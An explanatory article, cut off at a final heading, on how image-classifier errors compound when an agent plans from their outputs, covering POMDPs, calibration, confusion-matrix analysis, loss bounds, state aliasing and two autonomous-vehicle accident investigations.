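# How perception errors affect sequential decisions when an agent plans from classifier outputs

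## The system: images, a classifier, states and a policy

Many autonomous machines, such as robots and driverless cars, choose their actions in two steps. A classifier, usually a neural network trained on labelled images, turns each camera image into a guess about the world, and a planner picks an action based on that guess. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a centreline. A perception error is a wrong guess, or a right one with a misleading probability attached. In a single decision, the only harm comes from the wrong action, but in a series of decisions the error also changes where the machine goes next and what its camera records there, so the classifier's error rate alone is not enough to determine the loss.

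The effects are easy to compute in a small invented example, the crossing robot. A delivery robot stands in front of a crossing that is blocked with probability 0.2 and otherwise clear. The crossing does not change while the robot waits. "Go" earns 10 if the crossing is clear and loses 100 if it is blocked. "Detour" earns 0 either way. Each look reduces the reward by 1 and returns a label, "clear" or "blocked", which is right 90% of the time in either state. The robot may look any number of times, and the task ends when it goes or detours.

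The state is the set of facts that determine what an action will do. Here the only such fact is whether the crossing is clear. The image is only evidence about the state. Photographs of the same clear crossing at noon and at dusk differ in nearly every pixel, and in thick fog a clear crossing and a blocked one can look alike. The classifier assigns the image a label and a confidence, which is the probability it gives that label. The state named by the label is the perceived state, which may be wrong. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent knows to an action, such as "look once, go if the label is 'clear', otherwise detour". The value of a policy is the expected total reward of following it.

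With a perfect classifier, the robot looks once, goes in the 80% of cases where the crossing is clear and detours in the rest, for an expected value of −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 7. With no images, it can only go blind, for 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, or detour, for 0, so its best value is 0. With an imperfect classifier, a good planner achieves a value between 0 and 7. A planner that relies too heavily on bad labels can do worse than 0, the best value without a camera.

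If p is the probability that the crossing is blocked, the expected reward for going is 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p. Going is therefore better than the detour only if p is below 10/110, or about 0.091. If the crossing has an 85% probability of being clear, p is 0.15, so the robot should not go. Even when p is below the threshold, taking another look may be better than going.

The payoffs follow the classic tiger problem in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). An agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other door gives 10, and listening gives −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. With one action left, the agent should open a door only if the probability of a tiger behind it is below 0.10. The robot's cut-off is slightly lower because it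 can always detour for a reward of 0, while the agent's only alternative to opening a door is to listen for a reward of −1.

### Planning with and without sight of the state

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling and colleagues write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R):

- S is the finite set of states: clear, blocked, and a final state for when the task is over.
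- A is the finite set of actions: go, detour, look.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Looking changes nothing, so T(blocked, look, blocked) = 1.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, so R(blocked, go) = −100 and R(blocked, look) = −1.

The process is Markov, meaning that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns an action to each state, and its value V satisfies V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The crossing robot can use γ = 1 because each look has a reward of −1, so looking forever is never optimal.

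An MDP assumes that the agent always knows the state. A crossing robot that knew the state would never look. It would go when the crossing is clear and detour when it is blocked, for a value of 8. This is one more than the reference value of 7 because the robot avoids the penalty for looking.

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops the assumption that the agent knows the current state and adds Ω and O to the tuple, giving (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). Ω is the finite set of observations, here the labels "clear" and "blocked". O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. In this example, O(blocked, look, "blocked") = 0.9 and O(blocked, look, "clear") = 0.1. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) also includes the discount factor and the starting distribution over states in the tuple, and uses the name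 "vision POMDP" for problems in which some observations are images.

Treating each observation as if it were the state keeps the model simpler, but Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman warn in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that even the best policy of this kind can perform arbitrarily badly, because states that need different actions may look the same.

The agent can instead use a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states given everything it has seen and done so far. The crossing robot's belief is a single number, the probability of "blocked", which starts at 0.2 and is updated by Bayes' rule after every label. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that, given a correctly computed belief, no further detail of past actions and observations would add any information about the present state. A POMDP policy is therefore a map from beliefs to actions, and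 the 0.091 threshold is a value of the robot's belief. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves the matching result for a single decision, that an agent that maximises its average reward can discard everything about an observation except the probabilities of the states given that observation. The most likely state alone is not enough, because at the start it is "clear", and going on that basis loses 12 on average.

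### From image to label

The observation function O is easy to write down for two labels but impractical for raw images, because nobody can list every possible photograph of a crossing with its probability. The usual solution is to treat the classifier as part of the observation function and specify only the probabilities of its outputs.

A neural classifier outputs a list of raw scores, one for each class, which the softmax function converts into positive numbers that add up to 1. If z(k) is the score of class k, its softmax output is exp(z(k)) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)) over all classes j. For example, scores of 2.2 for "clear" and 0 for "blocked" give 0.90 and 0.10. The label is the class with the largest output, and the confidence is that output. Doubling both scores to 4.4 and 0 doesn't change the label but raises the confidence to 0.988. The outputs have the form of probabilities,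 but nothing in the formula makes them match how often the classifier is right.

A confusion matrix records how often it is right. For each true state it gives the frequency of each label. Over 100 crossings the robot's classifier should produce these counts:

| True state | Label "clear" | Label "blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (80 crossings) | 72 (90%) | 8 (10%) |
| Blocked (20 crossings) | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |

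The percentages in each row are the robot's observation function, Z(o | s), which gives the probability that the perception system outputs o when the true state is s. Scarbro and Mangal use such a function in their models. The error rates can differ. In *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (2026), an agent must tell food from predators, and one version of the model gives the two kinds of mistake different probabilities.

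The rows of the table show that the classifier is right 90% of the time in either state. The columns show how often each label is right: 72 of the 74 "clear" labels are correct, about 97%, but only 18 of the 26 "blocked" labels, about 69%. Clear crossings are so common that the few misread ones make up a large share of the "blocked" labels. If half of all crossings were blocked, the classifier would still be right 90% of the time in either state, and each label would also be right 90% of the time.

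Planners therefore prefer the rows. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a new policy changes which states an agent visits, and so changes any statistic that depends on the mix of states, but does not change the probability of each label in a given state. The rows still have to be estimated from test data, and the estimates are weakest where data are scarce. With 20 labelled images of blocked crossings, one image changes the estimated error rate by five percentage points, and a missed blockage is the mistake that carries the penalty of 100.

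### Calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. If a planner multiplies rewards by these confidences, any error in them carries over into its expected rewards.

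The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence. For each bin one takes the gap between the accuracy (the share of right labels) and the average confidence, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all predictions:

ECE = Σ (n(m) / n) × | accuracy(m) − confidence(m) |

Here n(m) is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total number of predictions. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example that sorts predictions for nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads into five bins. The two lowest bins are empty.

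| Confidence bin | Confidences | Right | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51, 0.58 | 1 of 2 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 3 of 4 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.062 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 | 2 of 3 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to about 0.104. Most of that comes from one picture of a dog, which the classifier labeled a toad with confidence 0.92.

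The figure depends heavily on the bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give 0.176, because the mistaken toad is now alone in its bin with a gap of 0.92. Simeone notes that no choice of bins can both average out the sampling noise and keep enough detail to show where the miscalibration is.

A classifier can also have a low ECE and still be useless. Suppose the robot's classifier ignored the image and always answered "clear, 0.8". It would be right 80% of the time, matching its confidence, so its ECE would be zero, but the robot would learn nothing from the image.

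The crossing example shows a less obvious failure. Suppose the classifier assigns 0.9 to every label it gives. It is right 90% of the time overall, so its ECE is again zero, but its "blocked" labels are right only 69% of the time and its "clear" labels 97%. Training on equal numbers of clear and blocked crossings could produce such a classifier. It fails the test of class-wise calibration, which Pavlovic presents alongside the usual definition of calibration: among all images to which the classifier gives class k the probability q, a fraction q must belong to class k. A planner needs this stronger property because it uses the probability of every state, not just the top one. In Pavlovic's example, two models give "no creature" the same top probability for the same road scene but divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". ECE treats the two outputs as equal, though a car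 might reasonably brake harder for one of them.

### Where the errors come from

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) separates three sources of uncertainty in a classifier's output, each with its own remedy.

Data uncertainty arises when the image does not contain enough information to determine the state. When fog hides the crossing or a parked van covers half of it, even an ideal classifier could only give probabilities. More training images of the same kind do not reduce this uncertainty, but a different measurement may. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that adding features to the input reduces this supposedly irreducible uncertainty in practice. For the robot, this might mean adding a second camera.

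Model uncertainty comes from training on too little data. If the training set contained only a dozen night scenes, the network's parameters are weakly constrained for such scenes, and a different dozen would have produced a different classifier. More labelled examples reduce this uncertainty.

Distributional uncertainty arises when the images in use are unlike the training images. For example, a robot trained in summer may encounter snow, or a kind of obstacle that appeared in none of its training images. The softmax outputs still add up to 1, and the largest may be high. The rows of the confusion matrix have changed, however, so the ones measured in summer no longer apply.

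Malinin and Gales use three terms for uncertainty, but many authors use only two, "aleatoric" for data uncertainty and "epistemic" for the rest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) observes that researchers use these two terms in different ways. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty remains after any amount of data from one source but disappears after a single observation obtained by other means, so the common description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data will remove is too simple. For example, even unlimited summer photographs may not reveal how snow affects the robot's classifier, while a few winter ones could.

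The softmax output does not show the source of the uncertainty. An output of 0.5 and 0.5 may mean fog or a scene far from anything in the training set, and the robot should respond differently to each. Malinin and Gales trained a network to output a distribution over probability vectors instead of a single vector. The distribution should concentrate on the even split for a familiar but ambiguous image, and spread over all possible splits for an unfamiliar one. On standard sets of small images, their network detected unfamiliar inputs and misclassifications better than earlier methods. However, the training requires examples of unfamiliar images, so somebody must decide beforehand what counts as unfamiliar.

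### Two parts or one network

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement, in which a perception part estimates the state and a planning part acts on the estimate, as the typical architecture of autonomous vehicles. The alternative is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns by trial and error to map images directly to actions. It needs no list of states and no labelled pictures, but it has no confusion matrix to inspect and must use the same rewards to learn both perception and action. With two parts, engineers can test the classifier by itself, replace it, and reason about how its mistakes affect the plan.

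Schäfers and colleagues compared the approaches on small simulated tasks, including a car at a traffic light (Intersection), a grid whose cells show photographs of flowers (FlowerGrid) and a walk across ice (FrozenLake). They included the same two reference points as for the crossing robot, a planner that always knows what the images depict and one that ignores the images. The end-to-end learner was a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run reward of each action. The table gives average discounted rewards, where higher is better.

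| Method | Intersection | FlowerGrid | FrozenLake, 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with perfect perception | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.31 |
| Classifier and belief-based planner | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end deep Q-network | −6.35 | 34.5 | 0.01 |
| Planner that ignores the images | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.23 |

The classifier and planner performed almost as well as with perfect perception on all three tasks. On a smaller 4 × 4 version of the ice task, every method that used the images did about equally well, except one slow planner. Part of the gap between the planner and the Q-network arises because the planner received the exact rules by which states change, while the Q-network had to learn them from 300,000 steps of interaction. The results could differ on tasks where nobody can write those rules down.

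## Acting on the classifier's top label: how mistakes add up

The simplest way to join a classifier to a planner is top-label planning, which treats the classifier's most likely label as the true state. Before the task starts, the planner solves the MDP as though the agent will always know the state, which gives a best action for every state. At each step of the task, the agent takes an image, the classifier labels it, and the agent carries out the best action for the labeled state. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) write this loop for a driverless car as a = π(f(s)), where the perception system f turns the state s into a perceived state and the policy π turns the perceived state into an action.

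The loop does not use the classifier's confidence, so a label with confidence 0.51 leads to the same action as a label with confidence 0.99. It also does not use the agent's earlier observations. The advantage is that planning takes little computation, because an MDP is much easier to solve than a POMDP.

The crossing robot looks once, then goes if the label is "clear" and detours if it is "blocked". Its expected value is 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 4.2, between the 0 of a robot without a camera and the 7 of one with a perfect classifier. The robot drives into a blockage in 2% of crossings (0.2 × 0.1). It never takes a second look because looking has no value in the MDP.

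### A randomised policy on the true states

The robot's rule is deterministic, but its behaviour would look random to an observer who could see the true states. It goes 90% of the time when the crossing is clear and 10% of the time when it is blocked, and otherwise it detours.

This holds for any top-label planner whose errors are fresh, meaning that the classifier draws a new label at each step with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Afsharrad and Lall (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Noisy State Observation*, describe such errors with a confusion matrix C, where C(s, ŝ) is the entry for true state s and label ŝ. The chance that the agent takes action a in state s is then

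π̃(a | s) = Σ C(s, ŝ), summed over all labels ŝ for which π(ŝ) = a.

Suppose the robot's classifier has three labels, "clear", "pedestrian" and "parked van", and the robot should detour around either obstacle. Suppose also that the classifier labels a pedestrian in the crossing "pedestrian" 70% of the time, "parked van" 25% and "clear" 5%. It identifies pedestrians correctly only 70% of the time, but the robot takes the right action for them 95% of the time, because it detours for both the "pedestrian" and "parked van" labels.

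The randomised policy makes it possible to compute the exact value of top-label planning without a simulation. Averaging the rewards and transition probabilities of each state over the actions the agent might take there gives a reward vector r and a transition matrix P. The value V satisfies V = r + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix P also defines a Markov chain, on which verification software can compute the probability of a collision. The calculation fails if errors are not drawn independently at each step. When fog or an awkward camera angle produces the same wrong label in image after image, the agent repeats the same wrong action, and a policy that draws at random at each step no longer describes its behaviour.

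### What one confusion costs

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with full knowledge of the state. V*(s) is the largest of these values, the one for the best action. The decision cost of reading state s as state ŝ is

Δ(s, ŝ) = V*(s) − Q*(s, π*(ŝ)),

the value lost by taking, in s, the action that is best for ŝ. It is never negative, and it is zero whenever the two states have the same best action.

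The crossing robot loses 10 − 0 = 10 when it reads a clear crossing as blocked, and 0 − (−100) = 100 when it reads a blocked crossing as clear. Weighting each loss by its frequency gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.8, which is the gap between 7 and 4.2.

Because the two costs differ by a factor of ten, the classifier's accuracy is a poor predictor of the robot's value. The three classifiers below are each correct 90% of the time.

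| Clear read as blocked | Blocked read as clear | Overall accuracy | Collisions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% | 10% | −3.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 2% | 4.2 |
| 12% | 2% | 90% | 0.4% | 5.64 |

A robot with the classifier in the top row would do better to switch off its camera and always detour.

Sadeghi and colleagues looked for the same effect in simulated driving, searching for sequences of perception errors that score well on the usual measures of detection quality but still make the car break a driving rule, for example by colliding. Their search removes one vehicle at a time from the perceived scene to find those whose absence causes a collision. For each such vehicle, it finds the shortest gap in detection that still causes a collision. It then makes small random changes that raise the quality score, keeping each change only if the collision remains.

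They found such errors for both planners they tested, in scenarios that included overtaking and turning at a junction. A quality score averages over all vehicles and moments, but a crash can depend on one vehicle over a short time. The tracking software in these tests dropped a vehicle only after a full second without a detection, so several short gaps did much less harm than one continuous gap of the same total length. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore also used a score that penalises the longest gap. The harmful errors were isolated among harmless ones, so the search proves that they exist but does not show how often a real detector would produce them.

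### The total loss over a run

The decision cost covers only one mistake. To get the loss over a whole run, we consider an agent that starts in state s₀ and follows the randomised policy π̃, with state sₜ, action aₜ and reward rₜ at step t.

1. The value of the agent's policy is the average of Σ γᵗ rₜ over all possible runs.
2. In any run, V*(s₀) = Σ γᵗ [V*(sₜ) − γV*(sₜ₊₁)], because every term after the first cancels with its neighbour.
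3. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the loss as the average of Σ γᵗ [V*(sₜ) − rₜ − γV*(sₜ₊₁)].
4. For a given state and action, the average of rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁) is Q*(sₜ, aₜ), by the definition of Q*. The bracket is therefore V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ), the decision cost of the label that led to aₜ.

The result is

V*(s₀) − V(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) Σ C(s, ŝ) Δ(s, ŝ),

where V is the value of the agent's policy, the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over labels. The weight d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in s, with later steps discounted. The total loss is thus the average decision cost per step, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, an average decision cost of 0.02 per step adds up to a loss of 2.

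The formula is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) used in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* to compare two policies in the same MDP. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* extend the lemma to policies in different MDPs. A designer needs this version if the planner's transition probabilities are also estimates.

The weights d(s) reflect how much time the agent spends in each state when it acts on the classifier's labels, mistakes included. If a wrong label sends a delivery robot into a badly lit alley, the time it spends there counts towards the loss, even though a robot with perfect perception would never have entered the alley. An engineer who tests the classifier only on images from well-driven routes leaves states like the alley out of the average.

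### How the loss grows with the length of the task

Suppose that a task lasts 100 steps, that each step done correctly earns 1, and that the classifier causes a wrong action at 2% of steps. If a wrong action forfeits only that step's reward, the expected total is 98. If a wrong action ends the run, the same classifier gives a much lower total. The agent then earns the reward for step t only if it has made no mistake up to and including t, which has probability 0.98ᵗ. The expected total is 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 42.5, and only 13% of runs reach the end. If each mistake instead forfeits five steps' reward while the agent recovers, the expected total is about 91.

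The worst case follows from the loss formula. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, let a task last H steps, and let the chance of a wrong action be at most ε at every step. A mistake at step t cannot cost more than the reward still available, which is H − t + 1. Adding this up over all steps gives

loss ≤ ε [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the horizon H. In the discounted setting, where no run can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), the same argument gives a limit of ε/(1 − γ)². The table compares this limit with the two tasks at ε = 0.02.

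| Steps in the task | Loss if an error costs one step | Loss if an error ends the run | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 1 | 18.8 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 57.5 | 101 |
| 200 | 4 | 151.9 | 402 |

The limit is nearly exact for short tasks, but it is useless at 100 steps, because an agent that earned nothing would lose only 100. The limit is too high because it counts possible mistakes in every remaining step, even though no more mistakes can happen once a run has ended. In very long tasks, the agent whose mistakes are fatal collects about 49 in total, regardless of the number of steps.

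Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, found the same quadratic growth in imitation learning, where a classifier learns to choose the action that an expert would choose. If the classifier errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, the extra loss over T steps can reach T²ε. One mistake can take the learner to a state unlike any in the training data, because the expert never visited it, and the learner may then go wrong at every later step. With a fixed confusion matrix, errors become no more frequent after a mistake, and the loss grows quadratically only because the agent may be unable to recover.

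A real agent can suffer from both effects, because images from the wrong side of the road are also rare in the training data of most road classifiers. Ross and Bagnell proposed two training methods that gradually hand control from the expert to the learner over several rounds, so that the learner also gets examples from the states its own mistakes lead to. They tested the methods with image inputs on the racing game Super Tux Kart and on Mario Bros. For a planner with a separate classifier, the corresponding step would be to collect and label images from runs in which the agent acted on the classifier's labels.

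### Several states under one label

An agent can also fail when every label is right. State aliasing occurs when several states that need different actions share one label. Suppose a robot must pass two crossings that look the same to reach a depot. At the first crossing, a left turn leads to the second, and a right turn leads around the block and back to the first. At the second, a right turn leads to the depot, and a left turn leads back to the first. Each turn carries a penalty of 1, and the classifier correctly labels both places "crossing".

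A policy without memory has only one label to base its choice on. Always turning left sends the robot back and forth between the crossings forever, and always turning right sends it around the first block forever. Choosing at random is better. With the best probability of turning left, about 41%, the robot arrives after 5.8 turns on average. A robot that remembers whether it has already turned left needs two turns.

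Jodogne and Piater (2011), in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies*, put an image classifier in front of a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns a policy from rewards by trial and error. They built an MDP by replacing each state in the recorded experience with its label and estimating transition probabilities and rewards by counting. They point out that the relabelled sequence need not be Markovian, because the label and the action may no longer be enough to predict what comes next. Some learning algorithms then converge to the wrong values or do not converge at all.

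The two crossings show how wrong such a model can be. If the records contain both crossings equally often, a right turn at a "crossing" reaches the depot half the time. The relabelled MDP therefore predicts that a robot that keeps turning right will arrive after two turns on average, but the robot actually circles the first block forever. The estimated probability also depends on how the data were collected. With twice as many records from the first crossing, it would be one third.

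To detect aliasing, Jodogne and Piater compare the model's prediction with each recorded step. For a step from state s to s′ with action a and reward r, they compute

r + γ max Q(label of s′, a′) − Q(label of s, a),

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. This quantity, an estimate of the Bellman residual, is zero at every step if the world is deterministic and no label covers states that need telling apart. In the example, with γ = 1, the model's value for a right turn is −2. A right turn at the second crossing costs 1 and ends the task, for a residual of −1 − (−2) = 1. A right turn at the first costs 1 and leaves the robot at a "crossing", for a residual of −1 − 2 − (−2) = −1. The opposite signs under one label reveal that the label covers two different situations.

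Jodogne and Piater's algorithm starts with a single label for all images. Wherever the residuals under a label vary too much, it looks for a visual feature that separates the high residuals from the low ones and splits the label in two. Chance events also spread the residuals, so it splits a label only if a statistical test finds a significant difference between the two groups. In a simulated maze with invisible glass walls and a floor covered in pictures, the agent saw only the patch of floor around it. The algorithm ended with 205 labels and chose the right direction at every sampled location. With a photograph of a subway station as the floor, it reached a nearly optimal policy with 149 labels.

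The method worked because every patch of floor contained enough detail to identify the agent's position. If two crossings produce identical images, no finer set of labels will separate them. Jodogne and Piater describe two early responses to this problem, avoiding the ambiguous states or giving the agent a short-term memory. The second led to the theory of POMDPs.

### Allowing for misreadings in advance

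A planner that knows the confusion matrix can account for the classifier's errors even if it uses only the current label. If the crossing robot's classifier errs with probability e in both states, following the label has an expected value of 7 − 28e, which falls to 0 at an error rate of 25%. At an error rate of 30%, a top-label planner still follows the label and gets −1.4 on average, while a planner that accounts for the errors detours without looking and gets 0.

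Such a planner can also choose compromise actions. Suppose the robot could creep across slowly, earning 8 if the crossing is clear and losing 10 if it is blocked. Top-label planning never creeps, because going at full speed is better when the crossing is clear and a detour is better when it is blocked. But with the original 90% classifier, creeping on the label "clear" and detouring on "blocked" is worth 0.72 × 8 − 0.02 × 10 − 1 = 4.56, more than the 4.2 for going at full speed on "clear".

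In the most direct study of this kind of planning, *Synthesizing Policies That Account For Human Execution Errors Caused By State Aliasing*, Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati (2021) model a worker who follows a fixed policy but sometimes mistakes one state for another, such as a packer who takes a medium product for a small one. They combine the worker's confusion matrix and the policy into a randomised policy, using the same sum that applies to a classifier, and search for the instructions whose randomised version has the highest value. They also model hesitation by assuming that a worker who wavers between two states pauses only if the policy prescribes different actions for them. The best instructions therefore tend to give similar states the same action.

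Without the pauses, finding the best policy means finding the best memoryless policy for a POMDP. This is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The problem is difficult because changing the action for one label changes what the agent does in every state that can produce that label. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used a hill-climbing search, which starts from a random policy, tries every change to a single state's action, keeps the best one and repeats until no change improves the policy. On 5 × 5 grids, which have about 10¹⁵ possible policies, the search found an optimal policy in all their settings within 30 random starts. They confirmed this with an exact method that examined between 113 and 741 partial policies. When distant rewards mattered more, the search stopped at suboptimal policies more often.

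They also tested the idea on 41 people, who saw coloured squares, some in very similar shades, and pressed the arrow key that a chart assigned to each colour. Participants made 26.3 correct presses on average with a chart that gave similar colours the same arrow, against 18.0 with a chart that did not. Most of the gain came from speed. About 6% of presses were wrong with the easier chart and 9% with the harder one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). A robot that acts on its top label without pausing would benefit only from making fewer wrong actions.

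All of this requires a confusion matrix, which Afsharrad and Lall show an agent can sometimes estimate without labelled test images if it knows how its actions change the state. The agent repeats one action until the mix of states settles down, records how often each label follows each other label, and solves for the matrix that would produce those frequencies. More than one matrix may fit. In one of their examples, two matrices that differ only in the order of their rows fit the data from two different actions equally well. Both actions led to an even mix of the two states, so the agent could not tell from the frequencies which row belonged to which state. For two states, they prove that a pair of actions determines the matrix if and only if the two actions lead to different mixes.

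### Two accidents

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle running the company's own driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had labelled her in the seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
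| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, in turn | Not moving, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its past positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. The sensors had the woman in view for more than five seconds, but the software kept losing the record that would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane. A steady label of "pedestrian", which the software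 never gave her, would have allowed it to predict from her speed that she was crossing, even away from a crosswalk.

A wrong label did more harm the closer the car got. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking only gradually. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 miles per hour has to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would reach an obstacle to stop in time. A wrong label 5.6 seconds before impact would have done little harm if a correct one had followed, but at 2.5 seconds the software still predicted a path for her outside the car's lane. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited another second before braking. Uber had designed it to wait in emergencies because of concern about false alarms.

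Perception was only one of the causes. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations in Volvo's simulations. The probable cause, according to NTSB's *Highway Accident Report*, was the operator's failure to monitor the road while her phone distracted her. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

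The second accident happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, when a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her at about 18.6 miles per hour and braked to a halt. Within a tenth of a second it moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. This account comes from Cruise's (2024) filing to its California regulator, which includes an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

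Exponent traced the second movement to an error about where the car had been hit. After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an immediate emergency stop and a less severe response, pulling over to the outermost lane, depending partly on the side of the impact. Just before this collision, the laser sensors that track objects had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. The recorded position was therefore wrong, and the software registered a side impact instead of a frontal one and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map of the lane's edge prevented the software from accepting the spot as a place to stop. The car stopped for good only when a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a fault response.

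The software's classification of the pedestrian had also become intermittent in the last seconds before the impact. Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the second movement, because the software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as it would to a collision with a pedestrian. Confusing the front of the car with its side changed the choice of stopping manoeuvre, while confusing a pedestrian with an unknown object did not. Exponent also judged that the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact. To do so, it would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the collision, roughly when the pedestrian landed in its lane, but it began to brake only 0.25 seconds before.

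## Predicting the system's failures from the classifier's errors

Investigators of the accidents in Tempe and San Francisco worked back from each crash to the errors behind it. Designers instead want to use the classifier's error rate on a test set to predict how often the whole system will break a safety rule.

Predicting how often the system will fail takes more than the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy is measured one image at a time, but a safety rule applies to a whole trip, during which the classifier may label thousands of images. Some wrong labels cause harm only if the next label is also wrong, and the machine's speed and brakes determine how many chances it has to recover.

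Under top-label planning, the crossing robot drives into a blockage in 2% of crossings. Suppose its round includes 50 crossings, each independently blocked with probability 0.2. The chance of at least one collision is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With a different classifier that is also right 90% of the time, the chance would be 18% if the classifier missed only 2% of blockages and 99.5% if it missed half. Reducing the chance to 1% would require a classifier that misses only about one blockage in 1,000.

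### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

The robot's crossings are easy to combine because each one starts afresh. In most tasks, the action taken on one label changes the state in which the agent records its next image. This is a closed loop, and its simplest model is a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities and contains no choices. The standard construction follows the algorithm that Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) give in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*:

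1. Estimate the confusion matrix C from labelled test images. If light or distance affects the classifier, estimate one matrix for each condition.
2. For a state s and each possible label ŝ, find the action that the controller (the part that turns labels into actions) takes when it receives ŝ.
3. Find the state s′ to which that action leads from s, and add C(s, ŝ) to P(s, s′), the probability of moving from s to s′.
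4. Repeat for every state, and mark the states in which the agent has broken the rule.

The probability of breaking the rule within n steps of s is then

hₙ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) hₙ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states, h is always 1 in the marked states, and h₀ is 0 in all others. Badithela and colleagues prove that the chain gives the system's true probability of keeping a rule if misclassification is the only source of chance.

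Engineers usually do the calculation with a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm, which can handle chains with billions of states. The user writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The chain's size depends on the number of states and labels, not on the size of the neural network, so the method works for networks too large to analyse directly.

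### A car approaching a pedestrian

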